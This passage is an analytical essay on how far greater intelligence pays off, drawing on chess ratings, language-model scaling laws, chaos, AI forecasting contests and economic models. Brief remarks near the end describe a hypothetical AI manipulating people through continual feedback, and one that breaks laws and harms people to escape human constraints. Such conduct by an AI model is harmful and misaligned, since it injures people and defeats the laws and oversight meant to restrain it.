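Luck could even make the highest earners less able on average than those just below them. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, in which each success makes the next more likely. This can help moderately skilled people a lot, but it adds little for extremely skilled people, who already succeed most of the time. There are so many moderately skilled people that the lucky ones outnumber the extremely skilled at the very top. Keuschnigg and his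 co-authors favour this kind of explanation, and Fortune (2023) quotes their view that extreme success owes more to "family resources or luck" than to ability.

But the plateau may not exist outside Sweden. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) similarly analyzed 336,000 Finnish men. His results nearly match the Swedish ones below the top tenth of earners, but within the top tenth, average ability rises even faster. The average man at the 90th percentile of earnings scored around the 68th percentile on the test, and the average man in the top 1% of earners scored around the 80th.

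Terviö calls his draft very preliminary and can't explain the difference. The two countries may separate wages from investment income differently, which matters most for the rich. Future high earners in Sweden may also have taken the test less seriously. Until someone resolves the conflict, the Swedish plateau is weak evidence that ability stops affecting pay.

Pay is also a poor measure of achievement, because it depends on bargaining power, choice of career and how much of a discovery's value its inventor can keep. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations. The chance of becoming an inventor rises steeply with ability. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of men with the top score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

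### What more computing power buys in chess

In chess, a researcher can vary one input and hold everything else constant. For example, they can give one copy of a program twice as much time to compute its moves as another, have the two play thousands of games and count the results.

Players' strength is measured on a scale devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

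$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

Equal players each expect to score 0.5. A player with a 400-point lead expects 10/11, or about 0.91.

In *How Computers Play Chess* (1991), David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that doubling a computer's speed adds 50 to 70 rating points. The table uses 60 points per doubling. For example, 1,024 times as much computation is ten doublings, which gives a lead of 600 points and an expected score of about 0.97.

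| Computation relative to the opponent | Rating lead | Expected score | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 times | 60 | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| 16 times | 240 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 1,024 times | 600 | 0.97 | 32 |
| About 1 million times | 1,200 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

Each doubling of computation adds 60 points to the rating, so the rating grows as the logarithm of computation. These returns diminish severely, yet a 600-point lead is enough to dominate an opponent almost completely. Each doubling also multiplies the last column by 10^(60/400), or about 1.41, so that column rises roughly as the square root of computation.

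These figures hold only if every doubling adds the same number of rating points, which stops being true as play approaches perfection. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess would end in a draw, though nobody has proved it. A program that wins 10% of its games against a slightly weaker rival and draws the rest has an expected score of 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 points. If it wins 2% and draws the rest, the lead shrinks to 7 points. Organisers of matches between top engines often choose unbalanced opening positions to reduce the number of draws.

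In 2007, a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw. Its program Chinook can always secure at least that, and no opponent, however intelligent, could beat it. But a stronger player could still win more often against opponents who make mistakes, so the value of extra skill depends on the opponent.

Computation is also only one way to improve. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Better methods made up for searching 10,000 times fewer positions a second. The computer scientist Ed Felten has used chess ratings to argue about machine self-improvement, but a curve that describes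 one program on faster hardware leaves out gains from better methods.

### How computation reduces a language model's errors

Language models also improve more and more slowly as computation grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured their average error in predicting the next token of text. When they used computation efficiently, the error followed a power law:

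$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}.$$

*L* is the error, *C* is the computation used in training, and *C*₀ is a constant. Doubling the computation cuts the error by about 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten cuts the error by 11%. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computation.

The picture changes if we set aside the irreducible error, *E* in the Chinchilla formula, and look only at the two avoidable parts, which shrink as the model and its training data grow. Computation is roughly proportional to model size *N* multiplied by the amount of data *D*. To find how quickly the avoidable error falls, suppose that *N* grows as *C*ᵃ, which means that *D* grows as *C*¹⁻ᵃ. The best balance makes both avoidable parts shrink at the same rate:

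$$\alpha a = \beta(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \approx 0.45.$$

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the avoidable error then falls as

$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx C^{-0.15}.$$

Ten times the computation removes about 30% of the avoidable error, and halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times the computation instead of a million. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, the formula gives a total error of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is unavoidable. Ten times the computation would reduce the total to about 1.86, which cuts the total error by 4% and the avoidable error by 30%.

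Neither percentage measures how useful the model is. The irreducible error includes details that can't be predicted from the preceding text, such as a stranger's phone number, and failing to guess them does no harm. The last small reductions in avoidable error may come from following a long argument or noticing a contradiction, so they could matter far more than their size suggests.

### How small errors add up over long tasks

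Reliability matters most in long tasks. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole task with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the probability becomes

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

An improvement of less than one percentage point per step raises the success rate on the whole task from 37% to 90%.

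We can also calculate how long a task each system can handle. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right, the number of steps that a system can complete with probability *s* is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{1-p}.$$

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, and with 99.99%, about 6,931. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the manageable task about ten times as long.

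Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this idea in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, told them which words to look up at every turn, and asked them to keep a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolated the ability to carry out many steps correctly. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

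But the errors were not independent. Models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because having their own earlier mistakes in the input made further mistakes more likely. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering greatly reduced it. The simple formula can therefore overestimate how much of a task a model will complete. It can also give too low an estimate, because many real tasks allow a system to check its work. A programmer who catches nine out of ten errors before they cause trouble cuts the effective error rate to a tenth.

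Toby Ord, a philosopher, asked in 2025 whether AI agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and the tasks it completes 99% of the time should be about a seventieth as long. METR found that year that the 80% tasks were closer to a fifth as long. This suggests that length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because some short tasks are unusually hard and some long ones unusually easy.

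METR also found that the 50% length for leading AI systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, with faster growth towards the end. This doesn't show that each unit of computation was achieving more, because developers were increasing the computation used in training several-fold each year and also improving their methods.

Compounding over many steps doesn't by itself remove diminishing returns to computation. If the error per step fell at the same rate as the avoidable error in the Chinchilla formula, halving it would take about 90 times as much computation and would double the length of the tasks a model could complete. Task length would then show increasing returns to accuracy but steeply diminishing returns to computation. Developers would see steady exponential growth in task length only if they kept multiplying the computation or found better methods.

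### Does intelligence grow as the logarithm of computation?

Some AI writers generalise from results like these and claim that intelligence grows as the logarithm of computation:

$$I = a + b\log_{10} C.$$

Every tenfold increase in computation then adds the same amount, *b*, to intelligence, so returns to computation diminish but never reach saturation.

One argument for this claim compares AI benchmarks with human IQ tests. As computation grows, an AI system's success rate on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. It typically rises from 10% to 90% as "effective computation", which includes the benefit of better methods, grows about tenfold. Psychologists find a similar curve when they plot people's chances of answering a test question correctly against their IQ. For a typical question, the same rise takes about 50 IQ points. If the two curves measure the same thing, a tenfold increase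 in effective computation is worth about 50 IQ points. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 tenfold increases, far more than anyone expects soon.

The 50-point figure is very uncertain. The TrackingAI project tests AI systems on IQ questions that are not available online, to reduce the risk that they have seen the answers. Scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026, or roughly 15 points a year. By one estimate, effective computation grew about tenfold a year, so each tenfold increase came with a gain of roughly 15 points, less than a third of the figure from the benchmark argument. Part of the difference may be because an AI system can master one type of question years before another.

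The comparison also has deeper problems. Scores on any test with a fixed set of questions must level off as they approach 100%, and the test's designers choose how hard the questions are, so we should expect an S-shaped curve whatever the underlying relationship. An IQ of 1,000 has no proper meaning, because there is nobody to rank at that level. Although some people have IQs 50 points higher than others, nobody thinks their brains perform ten times as much computation, so something other than the amount of computation must explain most of the differences between people.

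A more testable version of the claim doesn't use IQ. If success on a problem follows this kind of S-shaped curve against the logarithm of computation, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. In chess, where each doubling of computation adds 60 rating points, that factor is about 3. When a tenfold increase raises success on a benchmark from 10% to 90%, the odds go from 1 in 9 to 9 to 1, a factor of 81. Both cases are "logarithmic", but the same increase in computation has a far larger effect on the benchmark than in chess.

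Even if intelligence does grow this way, that mainly supports the claim that each further gain takes more resources than the last. It leaves open what each gain achieves. On the 50-point estimate, a machine with 100 times a rival's effective computation would be 100 points ahead, and could probably solve many problems that the rival almost never solves.

### What happens above the human range?

Chess, like Go, can be played better than the best humans play it. Chess programs passed them decades ago, and newer programs have kept beating older ones by wide margins.

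However, intelligence helps more in chess and Go than in most activities. A doctor who understands a disease perfectly may still have no drug for it, and some problems grow exponentially harder as they get larger.

The studies of people have a different limitation. They cover ability up to about the top 1 in 10,000, and they count achievements that humans have already shown to be possible, such as doctorates and patents. A mind far beyond that range might do things that no human has done, and these studies can't measure how valuable those would be.

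Extending a curve beyond the data is risky even in chess, because early results can look much the same whether or not the gains have a ceiling. Suppose one chess program gains 60 rating points from each doubling of computation. Another also gains 60 points from the first doubling, but each later gain is 5% smaller than the one before. After five doublings, the first program has gained 300 points and the second about 271, a difference that would be easy to miss in a modest number of games. After 50 doublings, the first has gained 3,000 points and the second about 1,108, and the second can never gain more than 1,200.

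Researchers could extend the measurements by using problems whose solutions people can check but can't find, such as conjectures whose proofs a computer could verify. They could record how much computation each new proof took and see whether success keeps rising at the same rate beyond human ability. They would still have to judge separately how valuable each theorem was.

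## How far can greater intelligence improve prediction?

Elections and next month's weather are harder to predict than a chess game, where players can see every piece and the rules never change. Part of what decides them is random (noise), too small to measure (chaos) or too laborious to compute (computational hardness). No amount of intelligence removes these obstacles, but they may still leave plenty of room to improve on the best human forecasters. Since 2024, several tournaments have tested this by comparing AI systems with skilled human forecasters.

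### Noise

Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Low scores are good. If an event has a probability of *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2.$$

A forecaster can eliminate the avoidable part of the expected squared error by stating the true probability, *p*, but the rest is irreducible. When the chance of rain is 70%, someone who says 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, someone who says 60% averages 0.22, and someone who says 70% averages 0.21, the lowest possible. Moving from 50% to 60% therefore reduces the error by 0.03, while moving from 60% to 70% reduces it by only 0.01.

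The probability of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. For a spectator, a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who filmed the toss with a high-speed camera could calculate the spin and predict the result much more accurately before the coin landed. Intelligence can therefore reduce an error that looked irreducible, by finding data that others overlooked or by working out what the data imply. As far as most physicists know, only quantum events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, stay random no matter what data the forecaster has.

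### Chaos

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could predict everything in the future with certainty because it knew the position of every particle and all the forces of nature. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply that many systems are chaotic, which means small uncertainties about them grow exponentially. Even a mind that knew the exact laws would need perfect measurements to predict such a system far ahead.

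If the initial error is ε₀ and it grows at a rate λ, the error after time *t* is ε₀e^(λt). A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size ε_max, so the prediction horizon is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

If errors grow exponentially at rate λ, they double every (ln 2)/λ. Making the initial measurement a million times more accurate extends the forecast horizon by about 20 doubling times, because a million is about 2^20. If errors double every two days, that adds 40 days. Adding another 40 would require a further millionfold improvement.

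Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table. If a player knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre, the uncertainty is as large as a disk after three or four bounces. If the player knows it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, the uncertainty still reaches that size after only 12 bounces.

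Better measurement extends weather forecasts even less. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster in small features than in large ones. An error about a storm system may take days to double, while an error about a single cloud doubles within minutes and then spreads to larger features. Finer instruments therefore confine the initial error to smaller features, where it grows faster.

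In a standard model of turbulence, an error in features half as wide takes about 63% as long to spread to larger ones. Suppose that the first halving of the smallest features the instruments can detect adds one day to the forecast. The second halving then adds 0.63 days and the third 0.40. Twenty halvings make the instruments a million times finer but add only about 2.7 days in total, rather than the 20 they would add if each were worth a full day. No number of further halvings would add noticeably more. Returns to measurement therefore saturate for the weather forecaster, rather than only diminishing as they do for the pinball player. Lorenz estimated that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable within a few weeks.

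Heninger and Johnson note that after about 10 days, weather simulations are less accurate than a guess based on historical records for the same place. Better methods might extend useful forecasts through part of the period between 10 days and Lorenz's limit, but they would not allow a forecast of the weather on a particular day next year.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that any system proved to be chaotic offers diminishing returns to intelligence. This conclusion is premature, because the logarithm in the formula describes returns to measurement, and a more intelligent forecaster might improve the measurements a little or a great deal. It also matters how fast errors grow. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but errors take millions of years to become large, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

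A forecaster can also predict averages after the details have become unpredictable. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but climate records show how often it rains there in July. Heninger and Johnson accept this, and think a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But they add that in some chaotic systems the averages drift unpredictably too.

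### Problems that take too long to compute

A problem can have a definite answer and no missing data but still take too many steps to solve. Suppose a planner has to make *n* yes-or-no choices and knows no better method than trying every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 10 more choices in the same time, because 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000.

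| Choices | Time at a billion combinations a second | Time at a trillion combinations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 37 years | 13 days |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 billion years |

The technology writer Ramez Naam and others have argued from examples like this that even a very intelligent machine would solve only slightly larger problems than people can. Naam points to computational chemistry, which remains difficult although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s.

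The essayist Gwern Branwen answers this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* by pointing out that proofs of hardness usually concern the worst case, and that most practical cases are easier. He cites planning software that solved a problem with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into that form. Trying every combination would have been hopeless, but the problem had enough structure that the software didn't need to.

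People also rarely need the perfect answer. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and the number of possible routes grows extremely fast as cities are added. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, a difference of less than 5 kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre trip.

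Gwern next replies that complexity theory ignores constant factors, the differences in speed that come from better code and hardware. These can make one machine thousands of times faster than another. How much this helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a thousandfold speed-up allows a problem about 32 times as large, but if it doubles with each variable, the same speed-up allows only the ten extra variables shown in the table. For the hardest searches, even a much faster machine needs a better method or an approximate answer.

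Small improvements can also have large effects. If a shipping company spends $97 for every $100 it takes in, better route planning that cuts its costs by 2% raises its profit by almost two-thirds. In a contest, an edge matters more over more games. A player who wins 60% of games, with no draws, wins about 68% of five-game matches and 98% of 101-game matches. A machine can beat people at a hard problem without solving it perfectly, as chess and Go have shown.

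Secret codes are an exception to the rule that worst cases are rare, because their designers choose problems that are hard to solve. But spies often get around a code without solving it, so a goal may still be reachable even when one way of reaching it requires solving a hard problem. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to tamper with them, and obtained keys through hacking and subpoenas.

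### Can AI beat a trained team of forecasters?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in forecasting world affairs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They believe such events are so inherently random that even the best possible forecasts would have a lot of error.

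Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction is imprecise, because they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If a machine beat human forecasters only because it was less overconfident, Narayanan and Kapoor might not count that as a meaningful victory.

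The closest test is a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of its professional forecasters, called Pros, answers the same questions as a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros for six seasons. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

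| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic. If the bots gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 50% chance, a score of −20 means the Pros gave it about 61%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 50.6%.

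The spring round compared ten Pros with ten bots on 99 questions, including how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing. The organisers hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. According to Metaculus, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

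The bots that matched trained forecasters in summer were the ten best of 274. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so an ordinary bot was still a poor substitute for a trained forecaster. The questions covered business, technology and sport as well as politics, so the series only indirectly tests a claim about geopolitics.

An AI won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that ended on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that this was the first time an AI had won. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

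The contest had hundreds of contestants, but the humans among them were whoever chose to enter, not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The article gives the finishing order without the points, so the size of the winning margin is unclear. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, while the contest was still running. Robert de Neufville, who wrote it, works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but he still considers these results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

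The Cup's scoring may also favour machines. Contestants earn the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, so a bot that checks the news constantly has an advantage over a person who can't. This is useful to anyone who needs forecasts, but the resulting scores reflect constant attention as much as better judgement.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, they could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters are therefore well short of the limit of prediction, even if superforecasters are near it.

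The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. For the first time, an AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, so they depend less on looking up data than the benchmark's other questions.

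But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. The institute estimated how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that such estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for setting improving machines against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its description of the method is correct.

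The market questions have another weakness, because contestants receive the current market price and can copy it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough results to analyse, 442 did worse than the price. None clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. (If 500 forecasters were exactly as good as the market, about 25 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5% standard.) An AI could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions without much judgement of its own.

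Some AI forecasters have made money betting against such markets. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September, and that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But the developer's return was the sixth-best in the history of the prediction market Kalshi, and people who rank that high among so many traders have usually been lucky as well as skilled.

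AI systems may also lag on questions that matter more to decision-makers, such as conditional questions. These are about how likely one event is if another occurs, for example a stock-market crash if a particular party wins an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these questions, and that experts thought they were still behind top superforecasters. Capable AI forecasters are also too new for anyone to have rigorously tested their forecasts over several years.

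Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds, but by a smaller margin than when they made it. No AI team has clearly beaten a trained human team, though the Pros' lead shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. The close scores could mean that both sides are near the limit of what can be predicted, or that the bots will soon pass people, as chess programs did. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

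The Pros and the bots were about equally accurate in 2026 but often disagreed, so neither team had quite reached the limit. When two forecasts are averaged, the squared error of the average is lower than the mean of their two squared errors by a quarter of the squared disagreement. If one forecaster says 60% and the other 80%, that reduction is 0.01. Over many questions, the average of two equally accurate forecasters who often disagree therefore beats both of them, so neither can have been making the best use of what they jointly knew. The guaranteed gain may be small, though, since a disagreement of ten percentage points reduces the squared error by only 0.0025.

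### Steering needs less foresight than predicting

People usually want a forecast to help them achieve something, and they can often achieve it without a long-range forecast. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that intelligence is mainly useful for pushing events towards a goal, and that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things.

In feedback control, a machine measures how far a system has strayed from its target, corrects it and then measures again. A robot could use this method to balance an upright broom whose tilt would double every fifth of a second if left alone. If the robot instead tried to predict the tilt ten seconds ahead without touching the broom, any initial error would double 50 times, growing about a quadrillion-fold.

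Keeping the broom upright is far easier. Suppose the robot can measure the tilt to within 0.1 degrees and correct it five times a second. Each correction leaves a tilt of at most 0.1 degrees, which grows to 0.2 degrees before the next correction, so the error never builds up. If the robot could act only once every two seconds, the leftover tilt would double ten times between corrections, to about 100 degrees, and the broom would fall. Quick reactions can therefore replace long-range prediction, if the robot can also move its hand fast enough.

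Pinball players use feedback too, since they watch the ball and hit it with flippers. A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that a ball being unpredictable when nobody is playing doesn't show that a player's skill has a limit. Heninger calculated a limit on how far ahead a player can plan, but a player who could return the ball safely every time would never need to plan 12 bounces ahead.

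The same distinction matters for influencing people. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) acknowledges that some behaviour is still predictable well in advance. A manipulator can also watch how someone reacts and adjust the next message, much as the robot adjusts its hand. Unpredictability therefore protects people less from a manipulator who talks to them every day than from one who must plan everything in advance.

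Another way to avoid difficult predictions is to make the world more predictable. Gwern gives the example of warehouse owners who put lines or barcodes on the floor so that robots can always locate themselves. He also quotes a prophecy usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, from a lecture on weather prediction around 1950: "All processes that are unstable we shall control."

Nobody controls the weather yet. Steering a storm would require both fast measurements and knowing which small push would send it in the right direction. A controller also has to predict at least as far ahead as its actions take to work. The robot's hand moves the broom almost at once, but a change in interest rates can take more than a year to have its full effect on prices, so a central bank still has to forecast inflation that far ahead.

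## When do experiments, equipment and other people hold back discovery?

Even a very clever biologist who wants to know whether a drug slows ageing in mice has to wait for the mice to grow old. The writer Kevin Kelly built a general argument on cases like this in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

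Kelly predicted that not much would happen on the day after a superhuman AI appeared. He was arguing against a scenario in which such an AI learns to design artificial proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the parts for a microscopic machine that can build better machines. Experiments on ageing take months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists could be a thousand times as clever and still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but someone then has to check the simulation against real cells.

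Two of these examples now look less one-sided. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins from existing data, although experimenters had spent decades collecting them. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, so physicists knew what to look for, but they needed a collider to confirm 48 years later that the particle existed. Kelly himself expected AI to speed up science. His argument counts against an overnight transformation, but we can't use it to determine whether a century of progress would take ten years or ninety.

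### Amodei's five factors

In October 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, tried to estimate how large the speed-up would be. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that outperformed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He doubted that it would transform the world within days, and he also doubted that it would add very little. His list of what would limit it has five entries:

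1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
2. Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Intrinsic complexity. This includes chaotic systems, which stay hard to predict.
4. Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow the use of new technology, as happened with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
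5. Physical laws. These include the speed of light and the minimum energy for computation.

Physical laws are absolute, but Amodei expects several other limits to loosen over time as intelligence "increasingly routes around" them. Biologists can't make a mouse age faster, but they might find a way to answer the same question with cells in a dish. Physicists who lack data can design a bigger accelerator, and governments might accept a better system of clinical trials.

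Human constraints are unusual because an AI could ignore them. Amodei assumes an AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people. One that broke the law and harmed people would face fewer delays, so these constraints offer little reassurance to anyone worried about dangerous AI.

### Could biology advance ten times as fast?

Amodei guesses that such an AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. If a shortage of intelligence is what delays these discoveries, more intelligence would speed up most of the field.

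He has several reasons for thinking so. The same few researchers often make more than one such discovery, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many successful projects were small and attracted little money. Some discoveries came long after they had become possible. Biologists learned of the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool.

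This evidence is suggestive but selective. A successful discovery looks overdue in hindsight, and nobody counts the other bacterial oddities that researchers studied for years without finding a use. A scientist with one success also finds it easier to get money and good colleagues for the next project. Amodei's company sells AI, so he has an interest in the answer. Even so, he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and the first attempt often fails.

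Clinical trials might seem to rule out even a tenfold speed-up. Amodei replies that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a great many patients to detect a small benefit. A standard approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here *p*₁ is the death rate without the drug and *p*₂ is the death rate with it. The constant 7.85 gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group if the drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 45%, but about 17 if it cuts the rate from 50% to 10%.

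A cleverer drug designer could therefore save time in the trial as well as in the laboratory. But a trial of 17 patients would probably miss a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, so regulators would still want larger trials to check safety. A drug against ageing would be harder to test, because its benefits take decades to appear. Researchers would need an early measure of whether someone is ageing more slowly, and they would have to show that it is reliable.

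### A model in which intelligence reaches a ceiling

Körding and Marinescu (2025) put the idea into a standard economic model in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, dividing the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector contains work that people can do remotely, such as writing software. The physical sector contains work that requires a body or a machine on site, such as surgery, classroom teaching and construction.

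They combine the two with what economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

*Y* is total output, *P* is the output of the physical sector, and *I* is the output of the intelligence sector. The weight τ represents how much the physical sector matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if above 1.

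With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, τ is 1/2 and ρ is −1, and the function simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2IP}{I+P}.$$

Suppose both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1. If *I* grows tenfold while *P* stays the same, output rises to 20/11, or about 1.82. Another tenfold increase takes it only to 1.98. Once *I* is very large, *I* + *P* is almost the same as *I*, so the fraction approaches 2*P*, which is 2 here, but never passes it.

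The ceiling disappears if the inputs are substitutes. With an elasticity of 2, the same function becomes

$$Y = \frac{\left(\sqrt{I}+\sqrt{P}\right)^2}{4}.$$

The table compares the two cases and the borderline case between them, an elasticity of 1, where output is √(*IP*). *P* stays at 1 throughout.

| Intelligence input | Output, elasticity of ½ | Output, elasticity of 1 | Output, elasticity of 2 |
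|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 266 |

Marginal returns diminish in all three cases. With an elasticity of 2, each extra unit of intelligence adds a little less output than the one before, but always at least a quarter of a unit, so total output grows without limit. Output approaches a ceiling only when the elasticity is below 1.

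Even then, the ceiling could be high. If the two inputs start out equal, the most that extra intelligence can multiply output by is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

In their main simulations, Körding and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 and give the physical sector a weight of 0.2. With these values, adding intelligence can raise output at most about elevenfold. They chose the weight for illustration and took the elasticity from data on machines and workers in American manufacturing, because nobody had measured how well intelligence substitutes for physical work.

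The ceiling also rises if the physical sector grows. In the worked case, with *I* at 100 and *P* at 1, doubling intelligence raises output from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling the physical input raises it to 3.92. An AI that helped people build laboratories and robots would therefore achieve far more than one that only thought better. Körding and Marinescu reply that physical things improve slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving every 13 years. The price of using AI for a given task has recently halved about every six months.

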